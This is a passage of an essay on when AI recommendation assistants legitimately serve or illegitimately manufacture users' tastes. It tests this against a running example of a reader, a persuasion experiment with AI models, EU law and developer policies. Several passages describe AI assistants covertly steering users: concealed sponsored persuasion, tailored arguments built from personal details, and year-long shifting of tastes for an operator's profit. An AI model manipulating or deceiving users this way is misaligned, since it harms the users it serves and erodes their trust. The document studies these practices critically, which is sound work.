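Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, expect that rule to recommend doing nothing in many real situations. They point to schools and public health campaigns, which most of us accept even though they deliberately shape what people want. For example, a ten-year-old who hates reading might veto every lesson that would later make her glad she can read.

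Their alternative includes a constraint they call reflective endorsement. It uses the preferences the person has at the end to measure how far she would have preferred a readily available alternative to what happened. A system may act only if this dissatisfaction stays below a set tolerance. The pupil's lessons would pass, but so would the cheap serial, since Ines is content in December. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, which would have to distinguish the serial from the lessons, since both satisfy reflective endorsement.

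### Consent to the change and to the method

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes meta-preferences from preference-change preferences, which concern how one's preferences are formed, and notes that the ends do not always justify the means. For example, Ines may want to enjoy demanding novels but not want the assistant to get her there by flattering her or hiding every easy book. If it used those methods, it would satisfy her meta-preference but violate her preference-change preference.

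They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the resulting preference. Learning and deliberately working on one's own character do not have this defect. They argue that people have good reason to prefer methods that avoid manipulation and help them towards their own goals.

Of the six tests, prior consent most clearly separates the requested change from the cheap serial. It would do so even if the two years involved the same books and left Ines with the same tastes. The sponsored pitch is disputed because she agreed to recommendations but probably assumed nobody was paying for them.

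Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should predict how an item would change someone's preferences, and ask whether the person is comfortable with that change before showing the item. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's contents. But one tidy detective story would barely change Ines's preferences, so she would sensibly agree to it, and to the next one. After a year of this, her reading would have narrowed without the assistant ever asking her about the narrowing. The assistant would have to ask about the cumulative change, perhaps by telling her in March that her list now covers half as many kinds of book as in January, and asking whether she minds. Counting kinds of book is easier than predicting how one book will change her preferences.

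We also welcome many changes that nobody asked us about. Nguyen picked up a taste for cardamom from her girlfriend, who never asked permission. A defender of consent can reply that the girlfriend was only making breakfast, and that permission matters when someone sets out to change a taste or runs a system that gains by changing it. This seems right, but it means we need to know the purpose of an influence before we can tell whether it required consent.

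There is a further problem even when somebody does ask. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) discusses a paradox adapted from Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about. If they don't, the change seems to be something that happens to her, not something she does. Callard answers that in aspiration, the values a person is working towards guide the change. On that account, Ines can consent to trying difficult novels, and withdraw if it isn't going well.

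It is unclear how many people have preferences of this kind. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, 70% agreed. Sugden objected that the question opened with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He thought it better to count how many people use tools that restrain them, and cited a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, whose "panic button" locked about 3,000 accounts a week. A reading assistant could offer a similar switch that broadened a person's list or kept it as it was. Use of the switch would be better evidence of consent than a line in the terms of service.

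Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference (a wish about one's own tastes) should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Ines once said, sincerely, that she ought to read more Russian novels, the assistant shouldn't withhold detective stories for a year.

### What survives disclosure

Asking whether an influence would survive full disclosure is appealing because it identifies influences that work only because Ines doesn't know about them. If an influence would still work once she knew about it, she presumably finds something in it that she is willing to act on.

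Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested something very close to the sponsored pitch. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers browse a real catalogue and choose one book to receive. They had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked to an AI based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The AI either placed sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or tried to persuade people to take them. The researchers also tested two variants of the persuasive AI, one in which they labelled the sponsored books and warned people about them, and one in which they instructed the AI to conceal what it was doing.

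| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books | Change in share keeping their book after learning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| AI, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| AI, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| AI, persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
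| AI, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

The share choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with labels and a warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The last column comes from a choice between keeping the book and taking a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of people kept the book at first, depending on the version. The researchers then revealed the whole design, including which books were sponsored, and let people choose again. Among people who had had a persuasive conversation, the share keeping the book fell by five points, so on balance roughly one in seven of those who had kept it gave it up.

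The persuasion therefore mostly survived disclosure. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books can't have been better on average than the rest, and the AI still got most people to take one. People who had used the persuasive AI also kept their books about as often as everyone else. Many of them may have been like Mary with her insurance, content with any of several books. If so, surviving disclosure is a weak test in matters of taste, because people who would be happy either way have little reason to reverse a choice when they learn what produced it.

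Even the warned readers learned only that the AI would promote certain books. Ines might react differently if she learned that the assistant had used her night shifts to pick its argument, so the result for the sponsored pitch is disputed. The result for the cheap serial depends on when she hears the full explanation. In January, it would probably have led her to refuse the stories, but in December she already likes them when she hears it.

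The test can also be too strict. Suppose a friend wants Ines to try poetry and leaves a collection on her kitchen table without comment, knowing that she resists anything people urge on her. The plan would fail if the friend announced it, but there is little wrong with it. We could instead count an influence as surviving disclosure if the person would not object on finding out. Ines probably wouldn't, so this version would permit the friend's plan. But it relies on the person's later approval, so it has the same weakness as Sunstein's standard whenever the influence has changed the person's taste.

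### Distance from the baseline

Comparing Ines's taste with what it would have been without the assistant avoids this weakness. The test does not depend on what she says after the change, so an assistant cannot pass it by making her content. It also requires no view about which books are good. It may be the most revealing of the six tests for the narrowing. If Ines would have started reading other kinds of fiction, then an assistant that keeps her reading the same kind has changed her taste relative to that baseline, although her taste looks stable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* similarly argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. People dispute the result only because nobody knows whether Ines would have read more widely.

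The requested change is the obvious counterexample, since it moves Ines a long way and she wanted it to. The natural reply is to exempt changes a person has asked for, which adds the consent test to this one. The baseline is also not always worth protecting. Without the assistant, Ines might have spent the year on an endless serial that a rival company was pushing.

The distance cannot be zero either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that when a system learns people's preferences and adapts to them, it changes what people do, which in turn changes what they prefer. Kanwal and Tran add that even asking people what they want helps to form the answer. If so, the good match has also moved Ines slightly, and a company using this test would have to decide how much movement to tolerate.

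### Inspecting, contesting and reversing

Gârbacea wants people to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, override particular inferences, and reset their profiles. Zhou and colleagues ask for similar controls. The practical case is strong because a company can build these controls without deciding what a true taste is, and Ines can use them for reasons no designer foresaw.

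In the case of the cheap serial, though, Ines may have nothing to correct, because by December the note records that she likes the serials, and she does. Gârbacea uses the term "preference laundering" for the way a system's own objectives become part of its users' preferences through long interaction. Once that has happened, an accurate profile of Ines will include the company's objective as one of her preferences. Deleting the note won't bring back the taste she had in January, and she probably won't want to delete it.

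The controls leave a different gap when the assistant's recommendations narrow than when it makes a sponsored pitch. As the recommendations narrow, Ines can inspect what the assistant believes about her and what it has shown her, but she has a much harder time contesting the absence of books she has never heard of. With the sponsored pitch, she can refuse the book and read the note, but she can't see which other arguments the assistant considered.

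Requiring that a change be reversible can also be too strict. Nobody can unlearn how to read, and we don't blame teachers for that. The better test is whether the person could have slowed, stopped or redirected the process while it was under way. The requested change passes this test easily, because Ines could have gone back to detective stories in any month. The cheap serial looks worse, because she couldn't have redirected a plan she didn't know about.

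### A line or only degrees

The tests based on purpose and consent handle the easy cases best. This gives some support to the view that a principled line can be drawn by the purpose and process of an influence, but not by its content. On this view, we can't tell whether someone manufactured a taste for experimental novels, cheap serials or cardamom by examining the things themselves. We have to ask whether the influence was meant to serve something the person wanted, whether she had agreed to be influenced in that way, and whether she could have stopped it.

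The view explains why two people can acquire the same taste from the same sequence of books and only one of them has a complaint. It also supplies the information missing from the story of Bob and Diana, whose numbers were identical. Diana could ask her trainer to nudge her when she is tired, but Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a system which optimises for people's current preferences risks shifting them in undesirable ways, and that avoiding this requires distinguishing legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

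Zhou and colleagues' framework suits this view because it treats some requirements as constraints instead of adding them to a total. If avoiding manipulation is a constraint, a system must not manipulate Ines even slightly, even if doing so would make its recommendations much better.

The opposing view is that serving a taste and manufacturing one differ only in degree. Kanwal and Tran hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so the practical task is to keep it within limits. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* raises the possibility that online recommendations threaten autonomy no more than word of mouth does, since people usually associate its loss with things like coercion and brainwashing.

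People who hold this view can point out that purpose and process come in degrees as well. Suppose an assistant ranks books by how well they suit Ines, plus some weight on the commission:

total = fit + (weight on commission × commission)

Suppose Book B carries a commission of 1 and Book A carries none. With accurate descriptions, their fits are 1.7 and 2.0, so the assistant recommends Book A as long as the weight on commission is below 0.3. At a weight of 0.1, the commission changes the choice only between books whose fits differ by less than 0.1, a difference Ines would hardly notice. At a weight of 10, it determines nearly every recommendation. Consent also varies by degree, from a specific request to an unread page of terms.

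Someone who believes in a line can put it at zero, because an assistant that gives any weight to the commission is working partly for someone else. This rule is clear, but it would condemn many ordinary businesses along with the cheap serial. It also seems wrong to treat weights of 0.1 and 10 as the same offence.

The view that there are only degrees is also incomplete. Kanwal and Tran's framework includes tolerances but doesn't fix their values, and they present it as a starting point. We also couldn't set a tolerance without deciding what to measure. If we measured only how far Ines's taste moved, the requested change would rank as the worst of the five cases. To rank the cases sensibly, we would have to measure how far the assistant served someone else and how far it acted without her agreement, the same things the other side uses to draw its line.

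The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. Purpose and process seem to be the right things to examine, and they clearly separate the requested change from the cheap serial. They do not give an exact cut-off, so reasonable people could disagree about the sponsored pitch and the narrowing. The distinction is still worth keeping despite these borderline cases, but a company that wants a rule its engineers can follow will need something more definite.

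### Choosing but not arguing

A simpler rule would let an assistant use inferred reasons to choose items, but not to argue for them. The assistant could use Ines's liking for solved endings to find tonight's book, but would describe the book as it would to anyone. This keeps the benefit that justified recording her reasons and prevents their most direct use in selling. Engineers could implement the rule fairly easily by showing the note to the part of the system that ranks books but not to the part that writes descriptions.

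Salvi and colleagues' results give the rule some support, because people chose sponsored books far more often when the AI argued for them than when it only placed them first. But the experiment didn't separate arguments fitted to the individual from arguments that would suit anyone. The rule would still permit generic persuasion, and we don't know how much of the effect would remain.

The rule handles the five cases less well than it first seems to. It allows the good match and blocks the tailored version of the sponsored pitch. But it also allows the cheap serial and the narrowing, because in both the assistant works by choosing books and never needs to argue. Since the rule covers only tailored argument, a company could obey it perfectly and still spend a year changing what Ines likes.

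The rule also forbids too much. If Ines asks why the assistant picked a book, the honest answer is that she seems to like solved endings. That answer is also a tailored argument for the book, so a strict version of the rule would stop the assistant from explaining its choice. We could fix this by letting the assistant mention any reason that determined its choice. It could then mention the ending in the good match but not in the sponsored pitch, where the commission determined the choice and the assistant added the ending afterwards to sell the book.

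Health advice needs a larger exception. Suppose Ines keeps skipping her blood-pressure tablets, and the assistant knows that she most values being well enough to work. A good nurse would explain the tablets in those terms, but the rule would require the assistant to recite the leaflet. Gârbacea argues that health communication has to adapt to a patient's literacy and culture. She treats tone, level of detail and technical vocabulary as clearly suitable for personalisation, but holds that the facts must stay the same for everyone. An exception on these lines would let the assistant adapt an explanation to what Ines can understand, but would still exclude the nurse's appeal to what Ines cares about.

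The nurse's appeal seems acceptable because the case for the tablets does not depend on it. Doctors can check whether the tablets lower blood pressure, and a conscientious nurse would stop recommending them if they harmed Ines. Thomas's case is different because he could reasonably accept or refuse his operation, and his doctor could lead him to either decision by choosing which losses to emphasise. A doctor who also knew what Thomas feared most would have even more control over his decision. When a medical decision depends on how the patient weighs one risk against another, it is much like a matter of taste, so a general exemption for health advice would leave Thomas unprotected.

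Teaching poses a similar difficulty, because the teacher who explained probability with penalty kicks would break the rule. In the requested change, the most useful thing the assistant could do might be to tell Ines that an unreliable narrator is another kind of suspect, and that she can catch him out as she would a murderer. The rule forbids this because it uses her reasons for liking detective stories to argue for a different kind of book. But she asked for this kind of help, and an assistant that added difficult novels to her list without explanation would be a worse teacher.

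A teacher can misuse the same permission. Zhou and colleagues warn that a tutoring system may seem helpful while weakening long-term learning. If the assistant made every difficult novel sound like a detective story, Ines might finish them all without learning to enjoy anything new about them.

With these exceptions, the assistant could use inferred reasons in an argument if those reasons had determined its choice, if the person had asked it to teach or persuade her, or if its advice rested on facts about her welfare that someone else could check. This version allows the nurse and the teacher and still blocks the sponsored pitch. But to apply it, an engineer would have to know why the assistant chose an item and what the person had agreed to, so separating the part that ranks books from the part that describes them would no longer be enough.

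## How laws, company rules and product designs draw the line

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Regulators can fine companies that break the prohibition up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the prohibition applies only where someone suffers or is likely to suffer significant harm, so it would rarely cover an assistant that uses a person's reasons for liking certain novels to change their taste.

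### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act covers AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first issued in February 2025, divide the prohibition into conditions that must all hold:

1. Somebody puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
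2. The system uses one of these techniques.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the guidelines, the prohibition also covers techniques that people know are influencing them but cannot resist, so the Commission has avoided the main weakness of defining manipulation as hidden influence. The prohibition can also apply when nobody intends the manipulation, a point that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also emphasises. The guidelines recognise that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, as the simulated therapy chatbot did. However, a provider that took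 suitable precautions does not breach the prohibition if the manipulation is incidental.

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require that the person's ability to make informed decisions be impaired. The guidelines count extreme poverty, debt and temporary unemployment as specific situations. They don't count loneliness, because anyone may experience it, although exploiting a lonely person may fall under the first prohibition. The same seems to apply to tiredness after a night shift.

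### The cheap serial under Article 5

Suppose a regulator investigated the company that spent a year getting Ines to like its royalty-free crime serial. The case would have to meet every condition:

| Condition | For the regulator | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique | The company planned the sequence to change what she reads | It described every book accurately and pressured nobody |
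| Material distortion | By December she chooses books she would have refused in January | She knew what each book was like when she chose it |
| Significant harm | She has lost a year of books she might have liked better | She enjoys the serial, and it has cost her nothing extra |

The regulator has a reasonable argument that the assistant distorted Ines's behaviour. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires understanding, among other things, how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour, and Ines did not know that the assistant was trying to change her taste. But a finding of distortion also requires that her ability to decide was substantially reduced, and it is hard to say when this happened, since each month's list differed only slightly from the last.

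The regulator would probably fail to show significant harm. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and take its severity, duration and reversibility into account. They say psychological harm can build up over time, which would matter if the serial kept Ines awake until she became ill, but she is well and likes what she reads. The company may have done the same to a million readers. Scale is relevant under the guidelines, but the effects on individuals should be material and significant in each case, so a million small changes of taste would not add up to a significant harm.

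The sponsored pitch would escape prosecution for a similar reason, since at worst Ines buys a novel she likes less than another. The narrowing would be even harder to prosecute, because the company could say it only gave her what she chose.

The guidelines come close to drawing a line based on purpose and consent. They describe lawful persuasion as transparent, respectful of people's choices and beneficial to both sides, as when a system makes personalised recommendations using transparent algorithms, user preferences and user controls. They contrast this with a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy, which resembles saving sales pitches for seven in the morning. They allow subliminal techniques for learning a language if the learner freely agrees and the system is open about what it does, which would also protect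 the requested change. But influence on the wrong side of the line is prohibited only if it is significantly harmful, and the guidelines say that the prohibitions should be read narrowly because they carry the highest fines.

### Behaviour and preferences

In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Matija Franklin and two colleagues criticised the European Parliament's June 2023 draft of the Act for prohibiting the distortion of people's behaviour without mentioning their preferences. A system could change someone's preferences long before it affected their behaviour, which might leave regulators with nothing to act on in the meantime. They proposed expressly prohibiting AI systems that "purposefully and materially manipulate or distort" preferences.

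The final text still refers to behaviour, so the criticism still applies. The Commission's guidelines reduce the problem a little by counting effects on how people form opinions and beliefs as part of impaired decision-making. They also say that a regulator need not wait for harm to occur. A regulator could therefore intervene while a system was still changing someone's preferences, if a harmful decision was reasonably likely to follow.

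For questions of taste, the Act's omission of the word "preferences" seems to matter less than its requirement of harm. Choosing a serial is behaviour, so the Act already covers the result of Ines's new taste. If legislators added "preferences" but kept "significant harm", the company would still win. If they also dropped the requirement of harm, they would have to define what it means to distort a preference. If they defined it by how far she has moved from her baseline, the requested change would count as distortion along with the serial.

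The final text is also narrower than the draft, which matters for systems that record why people like things. The draft listed "known or predicted personality traits" among the vulnerabilities that a system must not exploit. Franklin and his colleagues wanted to go further by protecting a person's whole psychological profile, including how suggestible they are and how easily they are swayed by the way a choice is laid out. The final Article 5(1)(b) mentions neither personality traits nor psychological profiles. The guidelines partly make up for this by giving persuasive messages tailored to personal data as an example of a manipulative technique under the first prohibition, but that prohibition again applies only where significant harm follows.

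### Rules for feeds, shops and adverts

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, regulates recommendations without requiring proof of harm. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, including which criteria matter most and why. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling.

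A version without profiling would help most with the narrowing, because Ines could switch to it and see books that her record would have excluded. It would do little about the cheap serial, since a company can promote the same stories to everybody without using personal data. Under the duty to explain, the company might have to disclose that royalties affect the ranking, if they are among the main parameters, but one line in the terms of service would not tell her that the assistant was adding more serials each month. The Act may not even apply to her assistant. It defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and disseminates it to the public, and a private conversation about a company's own catalogue does not clearly fit.

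Data protection law gives her a different kind of control. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she can object to a company using her data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and the company must then stop. The GDPR also gives special protection to health data, which might include a note about her sleep if it recorded insomnia. When Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ChatGPT's saved memories with the GDPR's definitions, it found personal data in 28% of them and specially protected data, most often about health, in 7%. More than half of the participants had at least one memory containing specially protected data, although OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive details. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time.

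Consumer law deals with the sponsored pitch much better than the AI Act does. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, in force since 2005, prohibits traders from hiding the commercial intent of what they tell consumers where this is likely to affect a purchase. It also treats search results as always unfair if they don't clearly disclose paid rankings. If an assistant's answer counts as a search result, the operator would have to disclose the commission even if Book B harmed no one. According to EU case law that the Commission cites, even accurate information can break the directive if its presentation misleads, so a truthful pitch that leaves out the unsolved subplot might count as misleading.

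The European Commission wants to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act, a proposal it announced on 11 November 2026 in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The Act would apply directly in every member state, and EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in it. The blog also noted that the European Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions, and the Act was still a proposal in December 2026.

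The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban fake claims that a product is running out, such as a false warning that a novel is about to go out of print, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports that the Act would let consumers turn off endless scrolling and autoplay, and would restrict personalised advertising and pricing that target minors or exploit vulnerabilities. A separate proposal published with it would let the Commission itself investigate large cases, and companies could face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

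Much will depend on what counts as a vulnerability. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* describes particular concern about the use of profiling and behavioural insights to influence purchases, especially when consumers are vulnerable because of age or other characteristics. Exhaustion might qualify, but a liking for endings that solve the mystery probably would not. Most tailored arguments rely on such ordinary likings.

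In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaigning organisation European Digital Rights, welcomes several of the measures but argues that they still leave users to do too much of the work. Her objection is reasonable for changes of taste, because Ines can turn off autoplay when it annoys her but has no reason to turn off a feature that is gradually changing her taste without her noticing. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves for later analysis whether the proposal protects people well enough from AI agents and personalised prices.

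American federal law has no equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which could include a paid recommendation that looks independent. It can also act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. The cheap serial would probably fall outside this definition too, because the injury is not substantial.

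### What developers tell their models

Developers can forbid things that the law permits, without first having to prove damage. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The December 2025 version says that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", for example by emphasising facts selectively or concealing relevant ones. It also says that the assistant may not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

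These rules would stop a model from promoting Book B because OpenAI profited from it. They are less clear about a bookshop that builds its assistant on OpenAI's model. The bookshop's instructions are not the model's own agenda, and under the Model Spec, the model should generally follow them within limits, including rules against deceiving users. The model could follow an instruction to add a few more of the house serials each month without telling Ines anything false.

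Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses the means of influence more directly. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when this is "accurate and relevant". It also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Businesses that build on Claude cannot instruct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency.

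The pitch about Book B's ending is accurate and, because Ines cares about endings, relevant, so it could pass the first of these tests. An undisclosed commission would make the disclosure test harder to pass. The constitution also says that Claude should not try to maximise engagement, and should consider whether people would endorse their reliance on it on reflection. This comes closest to the problem of taste, but the constitution doesn't say whether to ask Ines in January or December.

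Google DeepMind treats manipulation mainly as a dangerous capability. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which identifies capabilities that call for extra safeguards. The category covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviours in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. No reading assistant comes near this threshold. Like the AI Act, the definition mentions beliefs and behaviour but not preferences.

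An earlier paper from Google DeepMind is more useful for matters of taste. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between harm caused by what persuasion leads people to do and harm in the process of persuasion itself, such as a loss of autonomy. By that distinction, Ines could have a complaint about how the company changed her taste even if she is no worse off. But the paper does not bind the company's products, and somebody would still have to decide when a slow series of recommendations becomes a harmful process.

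### Adverts next to the answers

These policies matter more now that some assistants carry advertising. OpenAI announced its plans in January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, and on 9 February began testing adverts with adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, the cheapest subscription. The adverts are labelled and appear separately from ChatGPT's answers.

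OpenAI said in February that it chose adverts by matching them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier responses to adverts. Someone looking for recipes might see an advert for a meal kit. Advertisers would receive total views and clicks, for example, but not the conversations. OpenAI said it would not show adverts near sensitive subjects such as health or politics, and that users could turn off personalisation, delete the data used for adverts, or pay for a version without them.

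OpenAI's main promise about adverts is that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI keeps it, ChatGPT would recommend the book it rated best for Ines, and a publisher could only buy space for its pitch underneath the answer. This resembles the rule that an assistant may use inferred reasons to choose but not to argue, except that here the reasons are used to choose the advert. Past chats can contain a person's reasons, so Ines might see an advert for a puzzle subscription because she once explained that solved endings calm her, even though the advertiser never learns this about her.

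OpenAI also promised not to optimise ChatGPT for time spent. This promise may matter more for people's tastes than the one about answers, because the incentive to change people comes from what the company rewards. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it. They could test the promise about answers more directly, by asking the same questions from accounts with and without adverts and comparing many answers.

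Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI to personalise the posts and adverts they see on its services, such as Facebook and Instagram. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might later see hiking groups or adverts for boots. Meta excluded subjects such as health, religion and political views, and did not initially apply the change in the EU or the United Kingdom. Separating adverts from the AI's answers gives little protection here, since the adverts appear in another app. Google began testing adverts in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, in 2025.

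Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, promising that Claude would carry no adverts and that advertisers would not influence its answers. It gave the example of someone who says they are sleeping badly. An assistant without advertising can explore the possible causes, while one that depends on it has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a sale. Anthropic argued that even adverts kept separate from the answers create an incentive to keep people talking. The argument is plausible, but it also helps Anthropic compete with OpenAI, and subscriptions create an incentive to keep customers too. Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it changed the policy.

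### What a user can see and change

Product designers can also give Ines tools she can use herself. The table shows how much some of these tools would help in the three cases that most need a remedy.

| Measure | Sponsored pitch | Cheap serial | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the profile | Can remove the reason the pitch relies on | Little help once the profile correctly says she likes serials | Helps if she knows what to add |
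| Deleting memories | Makes the pitch more generic | Leaves her new taste as it is | May widen the list until the assistant learns her habits again |
| Labelling paid suggestions | Reveals the payment, if she notices | Helps only if the label covers the company's own books | No effect |
| Rewording her requests | Hides some of her reasons | No effect, since her choices are enough | No effect |
| Explaining what the assistant is promoting and why | Lets her allow for it | Could stop the plan in January | Helps if it includes what the assistant leaves out |

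After Ines deletes a saved memory, the detail may remain in an old chat or a connected app. Labels work only if people notice them, and about half of those who used the chatbot with a "Sponsored" link did not notice it.

Rewording is the least familiar of these measures. Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield, which predicts what an assistant might remember from a message and suggests a less personal version. For example, it would replace "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a question about strategies for quitting. They adapted three open models to do this, using examples from only five users.

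The researchers tested the suggestions on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that the reworded message revealed less about the user in 94% of cases for fine-tuned models and in all cases for models only shown examples. The researchers' own ratings were similar, and they judged that the reworded messages still produced useful answers in 87% and 91% of cases. These are good results for a small test, but GPT-4o only compared pairs of messages. The test did not check whether ChatGPT would save fewer memories or whether the tool's users would become harder to persuade.

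For Ines, the tool would remove the information that makes a record of reasons useful. If she wrote that she works nights and needs a solved ending to calm down, the tool might suggest that she ask for detective novels with complete solutions instead. She would still get a suitable book tonight. But the assistant would learn which feature she wants and not why, so it would have less to use in a sales pitch and be less able to suggest a comedy that would calm her just as well. The tool therefore seems most useful for people who want a good answer now and don't want the assistant to get to know them.

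Rahman and colleagues recommend that an assistant show which outcome its argument promotes, whose objective that serves, which personal details it used and which claims those details led it to emphasise. A notice that only calls a response personalised would not be enough, because their participants recognised the tailoring and still moved towards the AI's ranking. They therefore want people to have the means to contest an argument before it begins.

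They suggest showing users how the same evidence can support different conclusions, asking them what evidence would change their minds, and putting an unpersonalised version next to the personalised one. For Book B, the assistant would first show plain descriptions of both novels, then disclose the commission and explain that it had emphasised the ending because Ines works night shifts. She could remove that detail and see what remained of the argument.

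These measures would deal with the sponsored pitch better than a label, although Rahman and colleagues proposed them without testing them. They recognise that asking people for their views in advance is also risky, because a persuader could use the answers to work out whose views could shift the most. A full explanation before every novel would be tiresome, so it would make more sense to require one only when the operator gains more from one book than another, or plans to change what someone reads over several months.

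### Measuring decisions as well as ratings

A company could not use any of these tools to find out whether its own assistant was changing people's tastes. User ratings are a poor guide, as the stock experiment showed. Rahman and colleagues recommend reporting changes in people's decisions alongside their ratings. They cite a study in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that did most to stop them relying too heavily on an AI, and another in which people felt more emotional trust in the financial adviser that gave worse advice. A company that relied on ratings could therefore reject the design that protected its users best.

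To measure the effect of a single pitch, the company could record what Ines prefers before and after it. To detect a change in taste, it could run a version of the year-long reading experiment suggested earlier, giving a random tenth of its readers an assistant that does not use their reasons or favour any publisher. If readers with the ordinary assistant ended up choosing many more cheap serials for themselves than the others did, the assistant probably caused the difference, even if all of them were satisfied.

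Companies already run experiments like this to increase sales. But they would have to decide in advance what result would make them change the assistant, because the ordinary version might be earning more money by the time the results arrived.
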